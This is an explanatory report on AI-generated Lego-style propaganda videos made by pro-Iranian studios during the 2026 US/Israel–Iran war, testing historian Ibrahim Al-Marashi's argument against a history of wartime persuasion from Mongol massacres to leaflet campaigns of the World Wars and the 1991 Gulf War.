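# Iran's AI-generated Lego videos and the history of wartime propaganda

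## The 2026 war, the Lego-style videos and Al-Marashi's argument

During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, pro-Iranian studios published short animations that ridicule the US president, Donald Trump, and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In them, toy figures modelled on those in the Lego films act out the conflict. The studios made the videos with AI models that generate video from text or image instructions. Lego was not involved. The best-known videos came from Explosive Media, a Tehran-based outlet whose Persian name is Akhbar Enfejari. In April 2026 the historian Ibrahim Al-Marashi placed the videos in a history of wartime persuasion that starts with the Mongol armies of the thirteenth century and includes leaflets, radio and television.

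### A two-minute film from March 2026

One of the earliest Lego-style videos came from Revayat-e Fath, an Iranian state institute, and state television had broadcast it by 10 March. The video is titled "Narrative of Victory", lasts about two minutes and has no dialogue, according to The Daily Beast's *Iran Trolls Trump’s Epstein Files Woes in Lego Propaganda Video*.

The video opens with a Lego Trump, accompanied by Netanyahu and the devil, looking through an album labelled "Epstein file". This refers to the US government's investigative records on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. The government had released a large batch of them about a month before the war, and some people online speculated that Trump went to war to distract from them. Adnkronos' *Iran, Tehran’s ‘Lego’ propaganda, video shows Trump and Netanyahu with the devil* (2026) describes Trump in tears while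 Netanyahu consoles him, but a report by the news agency AFP, printed in The Express Tribune (2026), describes him as enraged. In both accounts, he then hits a red button and a missile flies off through the clouds.

In the next scene, girls in pink headscarves listen to a smiling teacher, who writes "My homeland is my life" on the classroom board. The screen goes dark, then shows a pink backpack and pink shoes lying in rubble. An Iranian officer picks up the bag, weeps, and then grows furious. bne IntelliNews' *Iran fights propaganda war with Lego Trump and AI rap* identifies him as a member of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that answers directly to Iran's supreme leader. The rest of the film shows Iran's retaliation across the region. AFP's reporters, whose account Space War also carried, took the lack of dialogue as a sign that the makers wanted an international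 audience.

The film's classroom has a real counterpart, though the devil and the red button are invented. On the first day of the war, US strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a port city in southern Iran (Rigot, with Mahsa Alimardani, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, 2026). The film's makers dedicated it to the schoolgirls who died there. Iran's embassy in The Hague put the number of dead schoolchildren at 168 in a post that 404 Media reproduced in *Iran Is Winning the AI Slop Propaganda War* (2026).

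Later videos were louder and funnier. McNeil (2026), in *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos*, describes one from Explosive Media's series in which an Iranian commander raps in English while Trump falls into a bullseye built of Epstein files. The New World's *Rats in a sack* describes another in which the toy Trump's right hand becomes bruised, a reference to real bruises that had set off speculation about his health. The video ends with him climbing onto a stage made of American coffins and holding up a victory sign.

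### The war in outline

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, US bases and American allies around the Gulf, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, a sea lane on which much of the world's oil trade depends. This was the second such war in nine months. In the 12-Day War of June 2025, Israel fought Iran, and the United States joined in by striking Iranian nuclear sites.

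Pakistan mediated a two-week ceasefire that began on 8 April, and Trump later extended it without an end date. Both governments declared victory, and McNeil reports that Explosive Media posted "IRAN WON!" and said Trump had surrendered. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum meant to end the war, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July.

Since then the two countries have not made peace, but they have not resumed fighting on the scale of the spring. In early November, after the Republicans lost control of Congress, Trump told CNN that renewed US attacks were "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress in talks, as Salem reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). A month later the talks had stalled. On 7 December, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), the two sides were still exchanging strikes, the US Navy was blockading Iranian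 ports, and Iran was claiming control of the strait. Al-Marashi published in April, so his account covers only the first weeks of a war that has now lasted more than nine months.

### Al-Marashi's argument

Al-Marashi is a historian of the modern Middle East who teaches at California State University San Marcos and at IE University in Spain. He has a personal connection with wartime persuasion. In February 2003, weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the British government released a dossier on Saddam Hussein's security apparatus that contained long passages copied without credit from an article he had written on Iraqi intelligence. His essay on the Iranian videos first appeared in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, and was reprinted in the South African newspaper Business Day.

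The essay is short and does not number its steps. Laid out in order, they are these:

1. Information warfare is as old as war. By the term Al-Marashi means the use of propaganda, deception and psychological operations against an adversary's morale and decisions. His example is the Mongols, who destroyed whole cities so that word would reach the next one and break its will before the army arrived.
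2. Each new medium opened a new front. After word of mouth came leaflets, which aircraft dropped from the Second World War to the Gulf War of 1991. Radio followed, with Hanoi Hannah taunting American troops in Vietnam and broadcasters inciting the Rwandan genocide in 1994. Cable television made 1991 the "CNN War", and social media came after it.
3. The conflict of 2025 and 2026 between the United States, Israel and Iran was the first TikTok war and the first major AI war.
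4. Generated video on social media crosses an enemy's borders in ways that earlier media could not, because anyone can make it and watch it anywhere.

Al-Marashi concludes that AI-generated video has "fundamentally altered" how states and non-state groups wage information warfare. He draws on media theory, using Marshall McLuhan's idea that a medium carries its own message, whatever its content, and Jean Baudrillard's idea of "hyperreality", in which people can no longer tell a simulation from the thing it simulates.

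### What he supports and what he asserts

The safest of these claims is that propaganda is much older than AI. Al-Marashi's argument depends only on propaganda having existed long before computers, and the Mongol example shows that it did, if the Mongols acted as he describes. This single thirteenth-century case cannot show that propaganda is as old as conflict itself.

Al-Marashi gives examples, about a sentence each, to show propaganda moving from one medium to the next, but they fit a looser pattern than the one he describes. The 1991 Gulf War appears twice in his list, once for its leaflets and once for its cable news. The Rwandan broadcasts, his gravest example of radio, came three years after this "CNN War". Old media evidently stayed in use alongside new ones, and a belligerent in 1991 could choose between paper and television depending on whom it wanted to reach. Al-Marashi explains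 what the senders of the leaflets and Hanoi Hannah's broadcasts were trying to do, but he offers no evidence that either changed what soldiers did.

Al-Marashi hedges his claim about firsts, saying the conflict "can be thought of" that way. His figures come from the 12-Day War, when the three most viewed deepfakes drew a total of 100 million views. A deepfake is generated or altered footage meant to pass as a recording of something real. One of his best cases, a picture of a downed Israeli F-35 that got 23 million views on TikTok, came from a flight simulator game, so it is evidence of a TikTok war but not of an AI war. Factnameh, a Canada-based group of Iranian fact-checkers, had already argued in *The First AI War* that the AI war label fit the Iran–Israel conflict of 2024 and 2025.

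There are earlier candidates, though. McNeil notes that Ukrainians were bombarded with AI imagery after the Russian invasion of 2022, and an analyst in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* dates the present style of war propaganda to the aftermath of the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. The claim to be first therefore depends on what counts as "major". An analyst interviewed by RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, said more carefully that Iran had used AI in influence operations before, even in wartime, but had never drawn so much attention with it. This claim about prominence is easier to defend than a claim to be first.

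His conclusion depends most on the claim about borders, which has the least support. His own examples show that leaflets crossed borders by aeroplane and that Hanoi Hannah's broadcasts reached American soldiers without anyone's permission. 404 Media offers a narrower version that avoids this objection. In the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, America's enemies aimed pamphlets, cartoons and broadcasts at troops in the field, and the material rarely got back home. Iran could now address the American public directly. On this account, what is new is the "speed and scale", not the crossing of borders or the use of toy bricks.

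Even the narrower version leaves open whether AI helped the videos spread. A clip from Tehran reaches viewers in Ohio because a social media platform distributes it, and the platform would distribute a hand-made cartoon just as widely. In 2020, years before any model could generate a film of this kind, China released *Once Upon a Virus*, a Lego short that mocked the American response to Covid. If AI itself made a difference, it should be in how quickly and cheaply a small team can make films, but Al-Marashi gives no figures for either.

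Borders still limit who can watch AI videos. Iran had severely restricted the internet during its crackdown on protests earlier in 2026, and analysts told McNeil that American or Israeli messages would have trouble reaching ordinary Iranians. Early in the war, Netanyahu tried to reach them with a video in which AI made him appear to speak Persian as he urged them to overthrow their government. Al-Marashi writes of AI video that "Anyone can make and view it anywhere". That was roughly true for viewers in the United States but much less so for those in Iran, which gave the Iranian government an advantage because it controlled its own network.

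His argument is stronger when he distinguishes the Lego-style videos from deepfakes. He calls the videos "obviously fiction", and viewers don't mistake a scene of a plastic president sitting down with Satan for real footage. By contrast, a deepfake that circulated on Facebook in 2025 showed Israeli officials begging for a ceasefire, and most of its force depended on viewers believing that the officials had really spoken. A Lego-style video doesn't depend on that belief, so fact-checkers can't discredit it by showing that the scene never took place.

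The distinction between deepfakes and open cartoons also limits Al-Marashi's argument, though he does not say so. Much of the essay's alarm is about "truth decay" and the "liar's dividend", the benefit liars gain when fakes are so common that they can dismiss genuine footage as fake. Deepfakes raise those worries, but open cartoons give viewers little reason to doubt a real recording. The cartoons can still make true and false claims about the world. "Narrative of Victory" shows a real strike on a school and also offers a motive for the war without supporting it. The toy style may make viewers more likely to accept the motive along with the strike, but Al-Marashi presents no evidence on that. He writes that the videos mocked Israel and the United States "very successfully", while McNeil, reporting millions of views in the same month, found it unclear how much influence they had.

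### Terms and measures

Propaganda here means communication intended to influence an audience's beliefs, feelings or behavior in the sender's interest. The content may be true. A photograph of a bombed school can be propaganda, and so can an accurate casualty list that an enemy reads over the radio.

Psychological operations are the planned use of messages and acts to affect the morale or decisions of an enemy, an ally or a neutral audience in a conflict. *Weaponising the mind*, by Dawson, Khan and Nartey, defines the closely related term psychological warfare more narrowly, as the use of communication to sway attitudes, emotions and decision-making. The definition here includes acts so that it covers cases like the Mongols' destruction of a city to send a message. It excludes propaganda for a home audience, so the memes that the White House published during the war, which McNeil describes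 as aimed at Americans, count only as propaganda.

Writers on the subject also classify propaganda by what the audience learns about its source. White propaganda names its source, grey propaganda leaves it unclear, and black propaganda gives a false one. These categories don't depend on whether the content is accurate. Revayat-e Fath's film is white, since a state institute made it and state television showed it. Netanyahu's Persian video is also white, even though AI supplied the Persian. The Facebook deepfake of Israeli officials is close to black, because it shows them delivering an enemy's message. Explosive Media is harder to place because the group uses its own name, but its relation to the Iranian state is disputed.

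"Slopaganda" is AI-generated content used as propaganda. The term comes from a 2025 paper by Michał Klincewicz, Mark Alfano and Amir Ebrahimi Fard, and combines "propaganda" with "slop", slang for AI-generated material that people post in bulk with little care for quality. It spread quickly because of the war. Alfano and Klincewicz applied it to both sides in an article that Interaksyon ran in the Philippines as *Slopaganda wars*, and Al Yafai (2026), in *Slopaganda Comes of Age*, used it for Trump's own AI-made memes. Journalists sometimes use the term too broadly. In early March the White House posted real strike footage intercut with clips from films, television and video games, which is propaganda but not slopaganda unless AI generated some of the images.

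These terms are not enough to tell whether one medium differs from another in any way that matters. That requires a common test, which Al-Marashi's article does not provide. He writes that digital technology and AI have "exponentially increased the speed, scale and sophistication" of manipulation, but he gives no baseline for any of the three. This report applies its own test, which has four measures, to each medium, from the Mongols onward.

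| Measure | Meaning | What Al-Marashi offers on it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The time from an event to the moment when propaganda about it meets its audience | A claim of exponential increase, with no times |
| Cost | The money, labour and equipment that it takes to make and deliver a message | A remark that AI makes propaganda "easily", with no sums |
| Reach | How many people outside the sender's control meet the message | View counts for fakes from 2025; for the Lego-style videos, only "enormous traction" |
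| Deniability | How far a sponsor can disown a message and be believed, or at least escape the consequences | Nothing directly; he calls the videos "Iran's" throughout |

Reach is the easiest of the four to get wrong, because views and impressions are not counts of people. An impression usually means that a post appeared on someone's screen, whether or not they looked at it, and each platform decides how many seconds of playback count as a view. One person can account for dozens of either. The 100 million views of the 2025 deepfakes therefore do not mean that 100 million people watched them, just as the number of leaflets dropped in a war does not show how many soldiers read one.

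## Mongol massacres as a message to the next city

The Mongol conquests are the oldest case in Al-Marashi's history, and their propaganda spread by word of mouth. In 1219 Genghis Khan invaded the Khwarazmian Empire, which covered much of Central Asia and Iran. Within about two years his armies had taken its great cities and massacred the people of several. People in towns further along the route often heard about this before the Mongols arrived, and had to decide whether to surrender. Al-Marashi could be right about the Mongols even if a Lego-style video does not resemble terror.

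Most of the evidence here comes from two writers with opposite loyalties. The Arab historian Ibn al-Athir wrote in *On The Tatars, 1220-1221CE* that he put off describing the invasion for some years because it horrified him. Juvayni, a Persian official who wrote a generation later, worked for the conquerors. He entered the service of Genghis's grandson Hülegü in November 1255, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica. Melville (2021), in *Juvaini's Account of Jalal al-Din Khwarazmshah and the Crossing of the Indus*, dates Juvayni's history to 1260 and calls it the first significant one composed under the Ilkhans, the Mongol dynasty that Hülegü founded in Iran.

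### How the threat worked

The Mongols first demanded surrender. In 1220 two of their generals, Jebe and Subutai, were chasing the defeated sultan, Muhammad, across Khurasan, a region now divided among Iran, Turkmenistan and Afghanistan. According to Juvayni's *The History of the World-Conqueror*, the generals sent envoys ahead to announce that Genghis Khan was coming and to warn people against resisting. Leaders who yielded handed over food and gifts and accepted a resident commissioner, the *shahna*, and in return received a document with a vermilion seal to show to the next Mongol force. At Nishapur the generals also handed over a copy of Genghis's decree, which promised mercy to anyone who submitted. Anyone who refused would "perish together with all his wives and children and kinsmen".

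The people of Zava, a town on the generals' route, shut their gates when the Mongols asked for provisions. The Mongols were in a hurry and rode on, but the townspeople beat drums and shouted abuse from the walls as they left. The Mongols turned round, scaled the walls on the third day and killed everyone they found. Juvayni writes that people across Khurasan "were seized with terror" when they heard. The ministers at Nishapur, the next great city, sent gifts and professed submission.

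Refugees, merchants and beaten soldiers could carry such news. One of the most effective carriers was the sultan, who reached Nishapur in April 1220, a few weeks ahead of his pursuers. He kept frightening its people with talk of the Mongols and urged them to scatter, warning that the invaders would spare no living creature.

News of how the Mongols had treated earlier towns helped the leaders of the next city decide whether to fight. If they fought, they would live only if the walls held, and if they yielded, only if the Mongols kept their promise to spare them. Leaders who cared above all about staying alive should therefore have yielded when they trusted the promise more than the walls. Massacring resisters made a lost siege fatal, whereas if the Mongols had only plundered the towns they stormed, a garrison could have fought first and bargained later. Sparing those who submitted mattered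 just as much, because no city would surrender on a promise it didn't believe. An envoy could state the threat and the promise, but only the treatment of earlier towns could make people believe them. Leaflets that announced a coming bombing later relied on a similar demonstration.

Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources* reprints Juvayni's account of Bukhara, where Genghis killed more than thirty thousand of the Turkic defenders but spared the townspeople. He then forced the fit men among them to join the attack on Samarkand, the next great city.

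Ibn al-Athir wrote that the invaders "spared none", and that even the Antichrist would be kinder, since he would at least spare his followers. This cannot be literally true, because Juvayni names several places that submitted and survived. But people who heard only Ibn al-Athir's version had no reason to surrender. The stories he collected are more about helplessness than calculation. One man told him that a lone Mongol horseman had met his party of eighteen on the road and ordered them to tie one another's arms. The others began to obey, but the man killed the horseman and they all got away. Ibn al-Athir admitted that listeners could scarcely believe such tales.

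### Khurasan in 1220 and 1221

Jebe and Subutai's sweep frightened people for a few months. Juvayni writes that once the army had passed, the rumours died down and people began to think of it as a flood that had rolled by. A false report spread in Nishapur that the sultan had won in the west. At nearby Tus, local troops killed the *shahna* and sent his head to Nishapur. Toghachar, a son-in-law of Genghis, arrived outside Nishapur with ten thousand men in November 1220. The defenders killed him with an arrow on the third day, and his force withdrew.

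At Merv, the threat at first worked much as Al-Marashi describes. When leading men there heard that a Mongol army was coming, they sent an envoy with tokens of submission. Opponents of surrender then backed a Turkmen leader who seized the city, and a former governor, Mujir al-Mulk, later took it from him.

Baha al-Mulk, a rival of Mujir al-Mulk, went over to the Mongols and set out for Merv with seven of them. He wrote ahead that seven thousand were coming, with ten thousand conscripts, and that they had razed two towns in a moment. The letter had the form of a Mongol threat, but Mujir al-Mulk's men were able to check it by questioning the messengers one at a time about the size of the army. When they learned the truth, they killed the messengers and sent out 2,500 horsemen. The Mongols took Baha al-Mulk to Tus and executed him.

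Tolui, Genghis's youngest son, reached Merv with a real army on 25 February 1221. He spent six days studying the walls and beat back two sorties on the seventh. Mujir al-Mulk then asked for terms, received promises and came out with gifts. Tolui had him list two hundred rich and prominent men, whom the Mongols questioned about their buried wealth. Over four days, Tolui's soldiers drove the people of the city out on to the plain. They kept four hundred artisans and some children, and killed the rest. Conscripts from Sarakhs, a town that had submitted, were especially savage because Merv's forces had handed over the judge of Sarakhs to be killed.

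About a month later Tolui was outside Nishapur. Its defenders had three thousand crossbows and three hundred stone-throwing engines, but they lost heart when they saw his army and sent their chief judge to offer tribute. Tolui refused the offer and detained the judge. When the Mongols broke in, they killed everyone except four hundred craftsmen, and Toghachar's widow rode in with her escort to join the killing. The Mongols had orders to leave the site fit for ploughing and not to spare even the cats and dogs. The soldiers piled the men's severed heads separately from those of the women and children.

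Juvayni says only that Herat suffered last. Other chronicles, including a local history that scholars recovered in 1944, describe two sieges. In the first, the people of Herat killed Tolui's envoy and fought for about a week, until their governor was killed. Tolui then went to the edge of the moat and promised to spare those who surrendered. He killed the garrison, about 12,000 men, but otherwise kept his word. This is the campaign's best evidence that the Mongols used mercy deliberately, because Tolui spared the other inhabitants even though they had killed his envoy.

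The peace lasted about six months. In November 1221, after hearing of a Mongol defeat at Parwan, in what is now Afghanistan, the people of Herat rebelled and killed the governors Tolui had left. Word of mouth had also brought them news of Mongol massacres, but the defeat evidently influenced them more. Another Mongol army besieged the city until June 1222 and slaughtered its people.

### Whether the message was the motive

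Al-Marashi's wording in Business Day, that the destruction happened "just so word of mouth would spread", implies that the message was its only purpose. Juvayni gives other reasons for many of the massacres.

At Zava the Mongols punished a refusal and an insult, and at Nishapur they avenged Toghachar. At Bamiyan, in the mountains of central Afghanistan, a bolt from the walls killed Genghis's favourite grandson. Genghis ordered the death of every living creature there and renamed the place "Bad Town". Balkh fits Al-Marashi's claim worst. Its leaders came out with gifts and submitted, but Genghis had the population killed anyway. The sultan's son, Jalal al-Din, was still fighting in the region, and the Mongols did not trust promises of loyalty behind their lines. The massacre made brutal sense as a way to secure the rear, but it was self-defeating as a message because it gave the next city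 reason to think that surrender might not help.

The Mongols also hunted down survivors, the people best placed to tell other cities about the massacres, which suggests that spreading fear was not their only aim. After Tolui left Merv, about five thousand survivors came out of hiding, and his rearguard killed most of them. At Nishapur he left four hundred men behind to kill anyone they found. During a later massacre at Merv, soldiers had a man give the call to prayer and seized those who came out to answer it.

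Juvayni was not present when Tolui gave his orders, so his explanation of the massacre is partly a guess. The heaps of heads at Nishapur seem meant to be seen, and the Mongol ruler Hülegü's later ultimatum shows that he expected his enemies to have heard of such massacres. The Mongols knew that word spread and exploited it, but the evidence doesn't show that they killed only to frighten the next city.

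The death tolls are even less certain than the motives. Juvayni reports that a respected local man and some companions counted the dead at Merv for thirteen days and nights and reached more than 1.3 million, excluding those in villages and hiding places. They would have had to count more than one body every second without stopping. A contemporary estimate for Merv was 700,000. Juvayni also reports that the Mongols killed another hundred thousand people there after a revolt that began in November of the same year. Other writers put the dead at 1.7 million in Nishapur and between 1.6 and 2.4 million in Herat.

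The historian David Morgan argued in 1986 that Merv, Nishapur and Herat could have supported only a fraction of the populations that the chroniclers' figures imply. The second massacre at Merv casts further doubt on the figures, since the chroniclers' accounts would require an emptied city to refill within months. Morgan and Timothy May, who wrote a later history of the empire, both treat the figures as a sign of a catastrophe too large for the people who lived through it to measure, and neither concludes that the killing was small.

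Inflated tolls could also have helped the Mongols, because a city that believed a million people had died at Merv had more reason to surrender. Baha al-Mulk's letter shows that someone working for them would turn seven soldiers into seven thousand. Juvayni also wrote for a court that relied on its reputation. But he attributes the count at Merv to a local notable, not a Mongol officer, and a grieving survivor could have exaggerated without encouragement. The Mongols plausibly benefited from the numbers, but it is a guess that they invented them.

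### Rulers who refused

The method failed even among people who had seen the killing. Merv's survivors rebelled in November 1221, about eight months after Tolui's massacre, and newcomers kept joining them in the ruins. In 1258, almost forty years after the fall of Khurasan, the caliph in Baghdad refused Hülegü's demand to submit. The Mongols sacked the city and executed him and most of his family. Even so, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Hulagu Khan*, the town of Mayyafariqin in upper Mesopotamia held out from late 1258 until the spring of 1260.

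By then Hülegü had taken Damascus and sent envoys with an ultimatum to Qutuz, the ruler of Egypt. Aigle (2005) points out in *The Letters of Eljigidei, Hülegü, and Abaqa* that very few original Mongol letters survive, and that the authenticity of those in other forms is open to question. The version of the ultimatum in De Re Militari's *Jumi'u't-Tawarikh, The Battle of 'Ayn Jalut (September 8, 1260)* (2013) comes from a history that Rashid al-Din, a minister of the later Ilkhans, wrote decades later. In it Hülegü says the Mongols have annihilated everyone who disobeyed them, along with their families and towns, "as has surely reached the hearing of all". Qutuz can either send tribute, come in person and ask for a *shahna*, or prepare for battle.

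Qutuz's commanders had certainly heard about the killings. One of them, Nasir al-Din Qaymari, granted that Hülegü's power was beyond description and said there would be no shame in surrendering to him. But he named four rulers, including the caliph, whom Hülegü had killed after making them promises, and said, "If we go to him he will do the same to us." The killings had convinced him that the threat was real, but also that he couldn't trust an offer of mercy, so news that should have led to surrender became an argument for war. Another commander, Baybars, advised killing the envoys. Qutuz had them crucified that night, so his officers could no longer back out.

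The Egyptians beat the Mongols at Ayn Jalut, in Palestine, in September 1260. Rashid al-Din cannot have known what each man said in council, so he probably composed the speeches himself. Still, he was writing for Mongol rulers and had little reason to invent a charge of Mongol bad faith. The size of the Mongol army also mattered, since Hülegü had taken most of his men home after his brother, the Great Khan, died. De Re Militari puts each side at about 20,000.

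Ibn al-Athir had earlier given an explanation of the Mongols' success in which fear matters less. He wrote that Sultan Muhammad had destroyed the neighbouring kings, so nobody was left to stop the Mongols when they defeated him. Egypt, by contrast, still had an army and a ruler willing to use it. It is therefore hard to say how many towns in Khurasan surrendered because they had heard about the massacres and how many because no one was coming to help.

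### Word of mouth on the four measures

News of a massacre could travel no faster than a rider, and a mounted army could sometimes keep up with it. Juvayni says that a month after Merv fell, nobody in Nishapur knew Tolui was approaching. The news also lost its effect within months unless the Mongols came back.

The Mongols needed an army to carry out a massacre, and they lost a city that might otherwise have paid taxes. People then repeated the story at no expense to the Mongols, who recovered some of their losses whenever a town surrendered without a siege.

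News of the massacres spread very far for the period, from Khurasan to Iraq and Egypt, though no one knows how many people it reached. The Mongols had little control over what people heard. A listener might hear that submission saved lives, that the Mongols killed everyone whether or not they submitted, or that someone had just beaten them.

The Mongols wanted cities to know who was threatening them. They sent envoys in the khan's name and sealed their documents, because a frightened city had to know whom to surrender to.

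## Leaflets dropped on enemy troops, 1914 to 1991

A leaflet let an army fix the wording of its threat or offer, which the Mongols could not do once refugees were spreading the story. French troops began sending leaflets over the German lines in August 1914, and during the war they used balloons, rifle grenades and the 75mm field gun to do it, according to *Cease Resistance* (1999), Sandler's history of the US Army's battlefield propaganda. Al-Marashi's examples in Business Day therefore start one war too late, with the planes of the Second World War.

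Armies had tried to persuade enemy soldiers to desert long before 1914, and both sides did so in the American War of Independence. By the First World War, rotary presses could print tens of millions of leaflets on cheap paper, trains and lorries could carry them to the front, and most enemy soldiers had learned at school to read at least a little.

### Balloons, aircraft and two death sentences

The British did not start using battlefield leaflets until the spring of 1918. Their airmen dropped them along with a newsletter, *Le Courrier de l'Air*, for French and Belgian civilians under German occupation. The Germans threatened to execute any captured airman who had flown such a mission, and they sentenced two to death but did not carry out the sentences. British commanders gave in and switched to unmanned balloons, which put no airmen at risk but drifted with the wind. American pilots knew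 of the threat and deliberately flew low over the German positions. In the last weeks of the war, the British went back to using aircraft too.

Heber Blankenhorn, a New York editor hastily made a captain, was at first the only member of the US Army's propaganda subsection. In July 1918 he reached France with a few other officers, including Walter Lippmann, later a famous newspaper columnist. They worked from half a room at the American headquarters in Chaumont. Blankenhorn chalked the leaflet totals on a map: four million over the British front, five million over the French, and none over the American.

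Blankenhorn and Lippmann had been planning a campaign about President Wilson's ideals for a just peace. On 28 August Joseph Stilwell, then an intelligence colonel, asked them for "papers to get deserters", because an offensive was near and he needed fresh information about the enemy units opposite. They gave him the papers. Only one of the leaflets the Americans later dropped was about Wilson's ideals.

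Sandler gives Allied propaganda a good share of the credit for the collapse of German morale in 1918. German generals did the same in their memoirs, but Sandler points out that enemy propaganda was a convenient excuse for losing.

### A pass with Eisenhower's signature

In the Second World War the Allies used a surrender pass, in German *Passierschein*, to try to make surrendering soldiers less afraid of walking towards men who had been trying to kill them. Army Talks (1944), a US Army pamphlet for the troops, describes gunners about to fire leaflets that included one. When a private asked "What does them papers say?", the psychological warfare officer handed round an English translation that he carried for the purpose. The pass ended with an order to British and American outposts that any German who presented it "is to be disarmed and made prisoner".

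German soldiers had to believe in the surrender pass and Allied sentries had to obey it, so it looked like a government document. The Mongols' sealed papers, which a town could show to the next Mongol force, had a similar purpose. *Some Psychological Lessons From Leaflet Propaganda in World War II* (Herz, 1949) describes how the best-known version of the pass changed between its first and sixth printings. Herz had been the chief leaflet writer at SHAEF, the headquarters of the Allied armies in western Europe, and his colleagues repeatedly asked prisoners what they thought of the pass.

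The first edition of the pass had the American seal and the British royal crest. After the interviews, the designers moved the German text above the English and added a note that the English was a translation, so that a German could see what he was handing over. They added General Eisenhower's signature, then printed his name as well when they found that Germans couldn't recognise the signature. They changed the colour from green to red to make the pass easier to spot on the ground, and added that it was valid for "one or several bearers".

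On the back of the pass, the Allies promised treatment under the Geneva Convention. A companion leaflet, which Herz ranked second only to the pass, listed the terms: quick removal from the fighting, decent treatment, the same food as Allied soldiers, hospital care, letters home and a return to Germany as soon as possible after the war.

Some true promises failed because soldiers didn't believe them. In Italy, Herz's team received a leaflet with photographs of prisoners in North America playing billiards and sitting in armchairs. The photographs were genuine, but prisoners at a camp in Aversa refused to believe them, and the team threw the whole shipment away. German soldiers also laughed at the true claim that prisoners got eggs for breakfast. Herz's writers settled on the slogan "It's no fun being a prisoner-of-war!" and presented captivity as grim but better than death.

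The Allies had to keep whatever promises they made, because soldiers decide whether to surrender partly by what happened to those who surrendered before them. The massacre at Balkh had hurt the Mongols for the same reason. Prisoners wrote home, and enemy officers could cite any mistreatment to their men. In Vietnam, communist officers warned their men that the South Vietnamese would torture and kill anyone who surrendered. *Psychological Effects of U.S. Air Operations in Four Wars, 1941-1991* (Hosmer, 1996) reports that South Vietnamese troops sometimes did mistreat prisoners and even defectors. Sandler judges the US Army's own record to be good except in the Korean War, when more than a hundred people died in violence between communist and anti-communist prisoners in badly run camps.

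False predictions could also do damage. Before the landing at Anzio in January 1944, the Allies prepared leaflets announcing that it would cut off the German retreat. The Germans contained the beachhead, then reprinted the leaflet and dropped it on the Americans to mock them. Herz thought this was foolish, because the Americans had never seen the German-language original and it was the German troops who needed to see that it was wrong. But he still concluded that a propagandist should never predict the result of a battle.

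The German command also threatened to punish soldiers caught with the "red safe-conduct", according to a catalogue entry in the Online Archive of California. Herz counted German counter-propaganda against a leaflet as a sign that the leaflet was working. Counter-propaganda does show that commanders were worried, but their worry may have been unfounded.

### Why German soldiers kept fighting

The sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz used interrogations of German prisoners to study why the German army held together for so long in a war it was losing. *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948) attributes this to the "primary group", the few men a soldier lived and fought with in his company. Shils and Janowitz wrote that Nazi convictions sustained the army's tenacity "only to a very slight extent" (quoted in Library of Social Science, *Great Authors on World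 War II*, 2016). The soldier's comrades mattered more because they gave him company and respect.

If that is right, most political leaflets addressed the wrong motive. Arguments against Hitler did not weaken a soldier's loyalty to the friends he would abandon by surrendering. Shils and Janowitz found that leaflets were more likely to work after retreat, heavy losses or encirclement had broken up the group and left each man thinking about his own survival. Even then, leaflets about how to stay alive worked better than leaflets about the justice of the Allied cause.

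Herz had reached much the same view through his work on leaflets. He aimed them at men who had lost hope of winning but would "never surrender" unless their position was hopeless. His writers praised the German infantryman, blamed his defeat on Allied tanks and aircraft, avoided criticizing Hitler and did not openly ask anyone to desert. The companion leaflet explained how a whole unit could surrender in good order under its senior sergeant. These instructions and a pass valid for several bearers allowed a man to surrender without leaving his group.

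Soviet propagandists at first called on German soldiers to overthrow Hitler. Herz, who had talked to Austrian communists involved in the propaganda, believed that this had strengthened German morale, because men in the front line could not possibly overthrow him.

The finding about ideology may be unreliable, because Germans in American camps had good reason to play down their Nazism. The historian Omer Bartov later argued that many soldiers, especially on the eastern front, went to war with Nazi beliefs, and that losses there were too heavy for small groups of comrades to last. The narrower point about leaflets holds up fairly well against this objection, since a convinced Nazi would have been no easier to win over with a leaflet.

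Leaflets addressed to Americans, including those written for Black soldiers, seem to have been even less effective. Sandler found no documented case since the Mexican War of the 1840s of enemy propaganda persuading an American soldier to defect in wartime. His evidence is that no enemy ever claimed one, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

### Twenty-nine million leaflets in two months

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United States assembled a coalition to drive it out. The US Army's 4th Psychological Operations Group, which had about 650 soldiers on the campaign, including reservists, produced the leaflets. Colonel Jeffrey Jones, who commanded one of its battalions, described the operation in *PSYOP in Desert Shield Storm and Urban Freedom*, published in Special Warfare. The American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, approved a plan in late August, but officials in Washington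 did not let it proceed until December.

Arab illustrators drew many of the leaflets, and the Americans tested designs on cooperative prisoners. Psywarrior's *The 4th Psychological Operations Group (Airborne) in Desert Storm*, the group's own summary, says the prisoners advised removing the colour red, which Iraqis read as a danger signal, giving the coalition soldiers beards, and adding bananas to a bowl of fruit. The group abandoned a drawing of a surrendering Iraqi with his family in a thought bubble because the prisoners had never seen thought bubbles and could not follow it. Pictures helped with men who read poorly, but the men still had to know the conventions used in them.

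Between 30 December and 28 February the coalition dropped about 29 million copies of 38 leaflets. They weighed roughly 29 tons and took 110 aircraft sorties to deliver. Transport planes released some 19 million from high altitude, and F-16s and B-52s dropped most of the rest in canisters that opened in the air. Balloons carried a few hundred thousand at most. According to an account held by the University of Leeds, the prevailing winds blew from northeast to southwest, away from Iraq.

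About 12.4 million of the leaflets were invitations to surrender or instructions for how to do it. According to The Independent, a soldier was to remove his rifle's magazine, sling the rifle over his left shoulder with the muzzle down, raise both hands, and wave a white cloth or the leaflet. Other leaflets blamed Saddam Hussein for the war or stressed that Iraq was bound to lose.

Iraqi officers forbade their men to touch the leaflets. Jones writes that the penalty for possession was death, and that officers claimed the paper carried chemical agents. Some soldiers told interrogators of a milder punishment, in which officers buried a man up to his neck in sand for an hour and then beat him. Many prisoners still had leaflets on them, including one who reportedly had 345, so Hosmer infers that such penalties were rare.

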